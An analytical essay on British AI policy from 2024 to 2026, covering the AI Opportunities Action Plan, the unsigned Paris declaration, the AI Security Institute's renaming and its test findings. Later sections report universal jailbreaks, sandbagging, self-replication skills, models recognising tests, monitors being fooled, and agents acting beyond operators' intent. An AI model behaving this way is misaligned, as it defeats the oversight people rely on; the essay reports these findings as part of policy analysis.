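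That promise makes the delay harder to defend. By January 2025 the institute had been working for 14 months. If that had not produced enough understanding for a narrow law on a few companies, Starmer needed to say how much would be enough. He set no test, so nobody could show that it was time to legislate.

### What the Action Plan does

Starmer and Kyle asked Clifford to write the *AI Opportunities Action Plan* within days of taking office. In its foreword, Kyle wrote that Britain risked falling behind America and China, and that it should lead on the opportunities of AI as it had on safety. Clifford made 50 recommendations to lay the foundations for AI, get public services and businesses to use it, and develop "homegrown" AI companies. The government accepted all 50, though some only in part, according to BCS, the professional body for computing.

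A large data centre in Britain needs planning permission and a grid connection, and either can take years to get. AI Growth Zones are meant to speed up both. The UK government's response to Clifford's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* describes a zone as an area with better access to power and support for planning approvals. Private companies pay for most of the construction. The first site was Culham in Oxfordshire, the headquarters of the UK Atomic Energy Authority, where the government looked for a private partner to develop one of the country's largest AI data centres.

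The state pays for public compute and lets researchers and start-ups use it free of charge. Clifford recommended expanding it at least twentyfold by 2030. The National Data Library is supposed to change what data the government collects and prepare public datasets for use in AI. The Sovereign AI Unit invests in British AI companies and gives some of them public compute. It has up to £500m, and its chair is James Wise, a venture capitalist at Balderton Capital.

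The Plan also kept the institute growing. The government gave it £240m in the 2025 Spending Review to test frontier models, do basic safety research and work on society's resilience, according to the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026) progress report. By then it had more than 100 researchers and had tested 30 models. The report called safety "a precondition for growth", roughly what Sunak had argued in 2023.

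Starmer's government gave regulators a new task, which RPC describes as a shift from enforcing rules towards promoting AI in their sectors. Each regulator is to publish a plan for enabling safe innovation and report on it every year. This is in tension with ministers' argument that Britain needs no AI law because its regulators are already dealing with AI. A regulator that must report every year on the innovation it has enabled has a reason to be lenient with the companies it supervises. Ministers can reply that sandboxes let regulators watch a product closely before it goes on general sale, but the government's own cross-economy sandbox, the AI Growth Lab, had reached only a call for evidence by January 2026.

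### Delivery after a year

In January 2026 the government announced that it had met 38 of the 50 commitments. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) graded this "a solid C; perhaps even a B minus", and noted that the government had met only half of the recommendations on regulation. The trade association techUK was more positive and praised the progress on foundations. Both used the government's own scorecard, which the prime minister's data science team had developed, according to The Stack's *Gov AI action plan turns one, what have they done so far?*

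Many of the commitments were to launch, fund or designate something, so the government could meet them long before anything was running. The progress report and the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026) infographic allow a rough separation:

| Instrument | Promised or budgeted | In place by January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Growth Zones | £28.2bn of investment, mostly private; £5m of public money for each zone | Five designated areas |
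| Public compute | £2bn; 420 exaFLOPs by 2030 | 21 exaFLOPs |
| National Data Library | More than £100m | Guidelines and a first call for proposals |
| Sovereign AI Unit | Up to £500m | £8m for drug-discovery data, some allocations of compute and a larger fellowship scheme |

The government advertised a tenfold increase in compute, from 2 exaFLOPs (billion billion calculations per second) in 2024 to 21 in 2025. Much of this came from Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol that Sunak's government commissioned in 2023 and that opened in July 2025. The target of 420 exaFLOPs is twenty times the 2025 figure, which suggests that the twentyfold expansion Starmer promised had hardly begun.

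The investment figures also need care, because the £68bn in the infographic is what companies have pledged to spend since January 2025. The progress report says the zones are already "generating" £28.2bn, but elsewhere it lists moving them "from designation to delivery" as work still to do. In July 2026, just after Starmer left, *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy* (Cavanaugh and Singer, 2026) said that the promise of thousands of jobs and billions of pounds for the North East remained unfulfilled. London still had 80% of the country's working data centre capacity.

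There has been more progress in public services. AI now helps radiologists with a third of the NHS's chest X-rays, about 2.4 million scans, and 1,000 officials in 22 local authorities use a government tool to take the minutes of meetings. These achievements are modest compared with talk of an AI superpower.

### Power, copyright and American companies

The most practical objection to the Plan is that Britain lacks cheap electricity and quick grid connections. Cavanaugh and Singer report that, by the government's own admission, some data centre projects face a 15-year wait for a connection, and that industrial electricity costs three times as much as in America. The government's answer is to offer energy discounts in the Scottish and North East zones, put zones near new sources of power, and have a special unit negotiate connections. Some of this will take a long time, because one of the new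 sources is a set of small nuclear reactors in North Wales that have not yet been built. In January 2026 Liz Kendall, who succeeded Kyle as technology secretary, lowered expectations by saying that Britain "shouldn't try to outrun the US or China" on data centres, The Stack reported.

Copyright caused a longer dispute. AI developers want to train models on books, music and pictures, and the creators of those works want control and payment. Starmer had promised a "clear and trusted copyright regime" in his January speech. But Pinsent Masons' *AI and copyright* reports that Parliament passed the Data (Use and Access) Act in 2025 without the protections that the creative industries and many parliamentarians had sought, and describes the Act as offering only steps towards possible reform. The government also set up a marketplace, the Creative Content Exchange, where museums and archives can license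 digitised works. Its pilot had 12 institutions in January 2026. The marketplace may help museums earn money from their collections, but it does not settle what developers may do with works they have not licensed.

The third criticism is that the Plan makes Britain more dependent on American companies. When Britain and the United States agreed a Tech Prosperity Deal in September 2025, companies including Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and Google announced £31bn of investment, mostly in AI infrastructure. The deal rested on an informal memorandum. *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions* (Kirkwood, 2026) reports that talks on the deal stalled and then restarted in February 2026, but that the two sides remained stuck on Britain's digital services tax and online safety rules.

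The American companies' pledges are about 60 times the Sovereign AI Unit's whole budget. The ratio exaggerates the problem because it compares data centres with stakes in start-ups, but American companies would still own most of the new infrastructure. Koopman (2026) reported in *'Resilience or reliance'* that British technology executives later asked Burnham for more than £20bn of sovereign AI infrastructure.

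Starmer's government responded by funding niches in which Britain might become important to other countries. On 8 June 2026 it announced £1.1bn for AI hardware (Koopman 2026, *Labour bets £1.1bn on Britain's AI chip race*). Cavanaugh and Singer think this is the right idea, because a country that makes chips or scientific models others need has something to offer in return for access to frontier AI. Britain's dependence on others for that access is also relevant to the missing bill, since Reynolds's fear that developers would withhold their models matters only because Britain has no comparable models of its own.

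### London Tech Week, June 2026

Starmer made his last major statement of AI policy in *Prime Minister's speech at London Tech Week 2026* (Starmer, 2026), on the same day as the hardware package and six weeks before he left office. He proposed to back British companies, keep the country "sovereign" and give working people security while their jobs changed. He rejected two alternatives, which were to "stick our head in the sand" and ignore AI, or to "remove the guardrails completely" and ignore the consequences.

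Few people propose either of the options Starmer rejected, so the choice was easier than he made it sound. He warned that without guardrails some communities might be left behind, wealth and power might end up in fewer hands, and children might face a more dangerous internet. Gina Neff had complained in 2023 that Sunak's summit ignored the concentration of economic power, which Starmer now gave as a reason for guardrails. But his warnings were about fairness and children rather than the weapons and loss of control that Sunak had talked about.

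Starmer was most ready to act on children's safety online. *Starmer warns Big Tech as social media ban looms* (Koopman, 2026) reports that the next day, ahead of a planned social media ban, he warned technology companies that the government would intervene if they failed to protect children. Less than four weeks earlier, his government had left the promised law on the most powerful AI models out of the King's Speech.

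## Did the renamed institute and the unsigned Paris declaration mean a retreat from safety?

In February 2025, Starmer's government made two decisions that looked like a break with Sunak's policy. On 11 February it declined to sign the declaration of the AI Action Summit in Paris, the third in the series that began at Bletchley Park. On 14 February it renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

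### The Paris declaration

Starmer sent Kyle, his technology secretary, to Paris instead of going himself. France and India chaired the summit, and participants came from more than 100 countries. The AI Action Summit leaders' *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) has a very different subject from the Bletchley Declaration, in which governments had warned of catastrophic harm. The Paris signatories wanted to widen access to AI and narrow the digital divide between countries. According to HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI*, their other priorities included trustworthy AI, less market concentration, good effects on jobs, environmental sustainability and better coordination of international governance. Sunak's critics had found market concentration and jobs missing from Bletchley.

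*UK just ‘didn't agree' with parts of AI summit declaration, minister says* (Figueiredo and Hersey, 2025) counted 58 countries, the EU and the African Union as signatories to the Paris declaration. The BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* gave 60 countries, which is right only if the two unions count as countries. Governments also seem to have kept signing. Deccan Chronicle's *AI Paris Summit launches platform to address digital divides* reported 60 signatories "so far", Climate Action reported 61 countries and the two unions, and HCAMag reported 64 signatories. China and India signed, but the United States did not.

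Downing Street gave two reasons for refusing to sign the declaration, according to LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns* (2025). It said the declaration lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and did not deal well enough with "harder questions" about national security.

Both complaints are accurate. On governance, The Brussels Times' *58 countries, excluding the United States, agree on open, ethical AI* (2025) reported that the signatories called for a "global dialogue", which commits them to little. On security, none of the declaration's priorities concerns weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control, and a note at the top limits the text to civil uses of AI.

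But neither complaint explains the refusal very well. The Bletchley Declaration had just as little practical detail, and Britain had been proud of it. The limit to civil uses followed the practice of the earlier summits, one of which Britain had hosted and the other co-hosted, though Britain could fairly have replied that the Bletchley signatories had still warned about biotechnology and cybersecurity. Downing Street did not object to the emphasis on open AI models, which appears in the text that the Prime Minister of Canada published. That would have been a specific objection on security grounds, because anyone can download an open model and strip out its safeguards.

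Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, told the BBC it was "difficult to pinpoint" what the government disagreed with. Feryal Clark, the minister responsible for AI, clarified little when she said there were parts of the agreement that "we didn't quite agree with".

### Washington's influence

Many people suspected that Britain simply wanted to stay close to the United States. The American vice-president, JD Vance, told the summit that too much regulation could "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". LBC mentioned reports that the Americans disliked the declaration's wording, which was said to include "sustainable and inclusive AI". Britain also had trade at stake, as President Trump was imposing steel and aluminium tariffs that would affect it. Downing Street denied the connection, saying "This isn't about the US. This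 is about our own national interest".

The circumstances count against that denial. Britain signed other agreements in Paris on sustainability and cybersecurity, so it had no general objection to the summit's themes. It said it agreed with much of the declaration, and signing would have had few drawbacks. Governments in that position usually sign and criticise the omissions in a speech. A wish not to leave Washington isolated would explain why Britain refused, though only timing and motive support that explanation. The trade body UKAI welcomed the refusal for two reasons that Downing Street had not given, the industry's need for energy and the chance to work closely with American partners.

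Even if Britain refused to sign because of Washington, the refusal is weak evidence of a retreat from safety. The declaration contained so little about extreme risks that a government could reject it and still take those risks very seriously. People who worried about other harms had more reason to be disappointed. In Full Fact's *UK's failure to sign AI Action statement undermines credibility* (2025), Andrew Dudfield, the fact-checking charity's head of AI, said Britain risked "undercutting its hard-won credibility" on safe and ethical AI. He mainly wanted action against AI-generated misinformation, and did not want technology companies to decide alone how to label it. Signing would not have changed that, but he was right that it would have shown a willingness to act.

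In July 2025 Twycross (2025), the minister for gambling and heritage, repeated the government's explanation almost word for word in a letter to Lord Effingham, who had asked about Paris in the House of Lords. She added that British AI legislation "must fit within a broader global approach to AI security". A government that ties its own law to global agreement has a strong reason to help write even the weaker international texts, so refusing to sign the Paris declaration did Britain more harm than she acknowledged.

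### New Delhi, February 2026

Narayan, by then the AI minister, represented Britain at the next summit, in New Delhi. Almost immediately afterwards, he gave the evidence published in the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026). He said Britain had led the launch of the new International AI Safety Report at the summit, with Yoshua Bengio, and had discussed child safety and violence against women and girls with India and other governments. Lord Rook asked about rumours that pursuing a technology deal with America was leaving Britain less connected to everyone else. Narayan answered that he had met the Australian, French and Norwegian ministers in India. Those meetings show that Britain was still talking to other countries, but not that it had the leading role he claimed.

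His remarks about the risks themselves were closer to a retreat from Sunak's concerns than anything the government had said about Paris. He praised Bletchley as a moment of British leadership, but called it "a very insular, elite conversation" about "super long-term risk". He thought it helpful that governments now discussed the harms people experience every day.

It also dated quickly. On 7 September 2026 Narayan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence update*, told Parliament that AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, had taken consequential actions beyond what their operators intended. OpenAI, Anthropic and the AI Security Institute had all reported such incidents over the summer. These incidents were a mild form of the loss of control that had sounded remote in February, and one case occurred inside the government's own testing body.

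### From safety to security

Kyle announced the institute's new name at the Munich Security Conference. The press release, the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, included two statements that do not fit together well. The institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech", and yet, according to Kyle, its work "won't change". The new remit compares with the founding one as follows:

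| Subject | November 2023 | February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks | Included | Kept, with closer ties to defence scientists and the National Cyber Security Centre |
| Crime | Cybercrime | Fraud and child sexual abuse named; new criminal misuse team, shared with the Home Office |
| Weak safeguards in models | Included | Kept |
| Loss of control | Included | Kept in Kyle's speech and letter, but missing from the press release |
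| Bias and discrimination | Included | Left to other programmes in the department |
| Disinformation and damage to democracy | Included | No work on freedom of speech; research on political persuasion continued |
| Psychological harm | Included | Not mentioned, but research on emotional dependence continued |

The speech that went with the press release shows that the government was still worried about loss of control, though someone who read only the release could easily have concluded otherwise. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, Kyle said that the institute's scientists wanted to understand how AI could undermine human control, and that losing control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic" and "must be avoided at all costs". Sunak had not put it so strongly at the Royal Society. Ten days after Munich, Kyle (2025) wrote to Chi Onwurah,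 who chairs the Commons science committee, that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them.

Kyle also widened the institute's work by telling it to take a leading role in testing models from any country, whether open or closed. A few weeks earlier, the Chinese company DeepSeek had surprised the industry with a powerful open model, which tests covering only cooperative American companies would have missed.

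The best argument against the new remit concerns bias. Kyle told Onwurah that his department was tackling it in other ways, such as the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports people developing remedies for discrimination. But unlike the institute, those people do not get to examine the leading models before release. When Narayan appeared before the human rights committee, Baroness Chakrabarti put it to him that Britain had a system of prior approval for medicines but not for AI. He replied that regulators mostly check whether a product complies with the law after its release, and that the institute assesses models beforehand. The second part of his answer no longer holds for bias, because the government had told the institute not to focus on it.

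Kyle's own defence was that the institute's staff "are not politicians" and should not decide what counts as bias. This is not very convincing, because a scientist can measure whether a model treats women's job applications worse than men's without deciding what is fair. His supporters have a better argument, which is that an institute with about a hundred researchers does most good where no one else can do the work. An employer that uses a biased model already breaks equality law, and anyone harmed can go to court. But nobody can sue a model for helping to make a pathogen, and few people outside government have the secret knowledge needed to test for it. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, said its focus had been on security "from the start", which exaggerates but describes fairly well where most of its effort had gone.

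The change narrowed the institute's remit on social harms but not on the extreme risks that Sunak had founded it to study. It was a retreat from safety for people who use the word to mean protection from discrimination.

On the same day, the government announced an agreement with Anthropic to look at how the company's AI could improve public services, and it hoped to sign more like it. The agreement deserved more attention than the institute's new name, because a government that wants a company's help with its hospitals and tax offices has less reason to challenge that company over a bad test result. In September 2026 Onwurah objected to a related problem in *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), a letter to Narayan. Matt Clifford, author of the Action Plan, had accepted a global lobbying role at Anthropic and intended to remain chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds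 research. She called this "a clear conflict of interest".

### The institute's work since the change of name

The AI Security Institute's budget and research do not suggest that it cut back on safety after the name change. In mid-2026 it listed funding of £66m a year and more than 100 technical staff, about three times as many as in May 2024. It worked on what most researchers mean by AI safety, including alignment, the study of whether AI systems reliably do what people intend, and control, the study of how to supervise them if they do not. It also studied whether AI could do its own research, copy itself, manipulate people or escape supervision. More than £15m was available in grants to outside researchers, and Narayan said other countries had joined Britain in its fund for alignment research.

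The institute published its first Frontier AI Trends Report in December 2025, based on two years of tests of more than 30 models. techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) summarises the findings. The testers found a universal jailbreak, a method that reliably gets round a model's safeguards, for every system they examined. Some companies had made these jailbreaks much harder to find, especially for requests about biological weapons, but more capable models did not always have better safeguards. Open models were four to eight months behind the best closed ones, so a dangerous ability that a company guards today may be freely available within a year.

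On loss of control, models were getting better at the skills needed to copy themselves across the internet, but would probably have failed outside the laboratory. Some could also deliberately do badly on tests when told to, which researchers call sandbagging. The institute had not caught any model sandbagging during its ordinary tests, but warned that its detection methods might work less well on stronger models.

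The institute had kept more of its old remit than the press release suggested. Ten months after Kyle had supposedly narrowed its work to security, its report also had a chapter on social effects. A substantial minority of British people had used AI for emotional support or company. Larger models were more persuasive about politics, and the changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. In realistic settings, however, models seemed to spread false beliefs no more than people's own internet searches did.

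The tests have also shown how fast the danger is growing. In the December 2025 report, models still struggled with realistic cyberattacks that require success at several stages. But results the institute published in May 2026 showed that the length of the cyber tasks models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024, a rate of about fivefold a year. The newest models were well ahead of that trend, as Narayan told Parliament.

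Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, call the institute highly effective and credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before models were released. But they point out that it still depends on the companies' goodwill, which another government can override. In September 2026 the White House asked the leading American developers to withhold new models from the institute until American agencies had finished their own reviews. The institute regained access after 17 days. If Britain stayed out of the Paris declaration partly to keep Washington's goodwill, that goodwill did not protect its access to new American models, which was what it most needed from the United States.

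Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude that the institute should rely less on early access and help build a British industry of independent AI testers. The institute's free testing software, Inspect, would be a good start, because safety institutes in several other countries already use it. These changes would make the institute more useful if developers shut it out again, though private testers would also need the developers' permission.

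By November 2026 the AI Security Institute had moved from the science department to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister and coordinates the rest of government. The move took the institute back towards its position in 2023, when Hogarth reported directly to Sunak. Being close to the prime minister makes the institute's warnings harder to overlook, though it gives the institute no new powers over companies.

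### AI that builds AI

The institute's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, sent Burnham such a warning on 29 November 2026. The government published their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) the next day. The letter concerns AI companies' growing use of their own models to develop the next ones. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published at the same time, explains the feedback loop in which better AI does more research and that research produces better AI. If the loop needed no human involvement, researchers would call it recursive self-improvement.

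De Zoete and Burnikell thought that prospect had "come a lot closer in recent months", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Though "highly uncertain", they believed AI's abilities could grow faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. They also saw no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that the doubling time for cyber tasks was previously eight months, so the pace has quickened.

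ai-monitor's *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026), a post on a German blog, summarises more of the evidence. At Anthropic, AI led 26% of research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The company's automated monitor had flagged about 100,000 records of its agents' work, and people had read about 50 of them. OpenAI's model GPT-6.2 Astra noticed that it was being tested in 85% of the institute's runs, although the testers had tried to disguise them. The same model also did badly as a supervisor. It missed 19% of another model's known violations, and 51% when it could read that model's written reasoning as well, so the extra information made it easier to fool.

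These figures are a problem for the institute's own method, because a model's good behaviour in a test proves much less if the model can tell the test from real use. Testing before release may also come too late. According to ai-monitor's description of the letter, companies use their strongest models internally for months before outsiders see them, so a company could build a model's successor before the institute had examined the original. Runaway improvement isn't certain, and the primer says there are reasons progress could slow. But the institute is plainly not treating loss of control as a distant question.

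Burnham isn't either. He called for humans to keep control of AI when he appeared before the Liaison Committee the day after the letter. The Prime Minister's Office set out the "Manchester Compact", the international agreement he wants from Britain's G20 presidency. It has four "guardrails". People must be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers must be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts must be able to check how developers manage those risks. And AI must serve the public good and be kept from bad actors.

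Burnham will chair a new cabinet committee on AI. The Budget had also provided another £500m, which must cover cyber defences and protecting schools, hospitals and councils as well as testing frontier models. He asked companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with independent evaluation, which they can refuse. He told MPs that it was not "all doom" and that he did not want to be alarmist, much as Sunak had in 2023.

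Britain rejected the Paris declaration because it lacked practical clarity on global governance, and the compact will have to meet the same standard. Burnham has not yet explained who would choose the independent experts or what would happen to a developer that turned them away. The institute has promised details of proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami.
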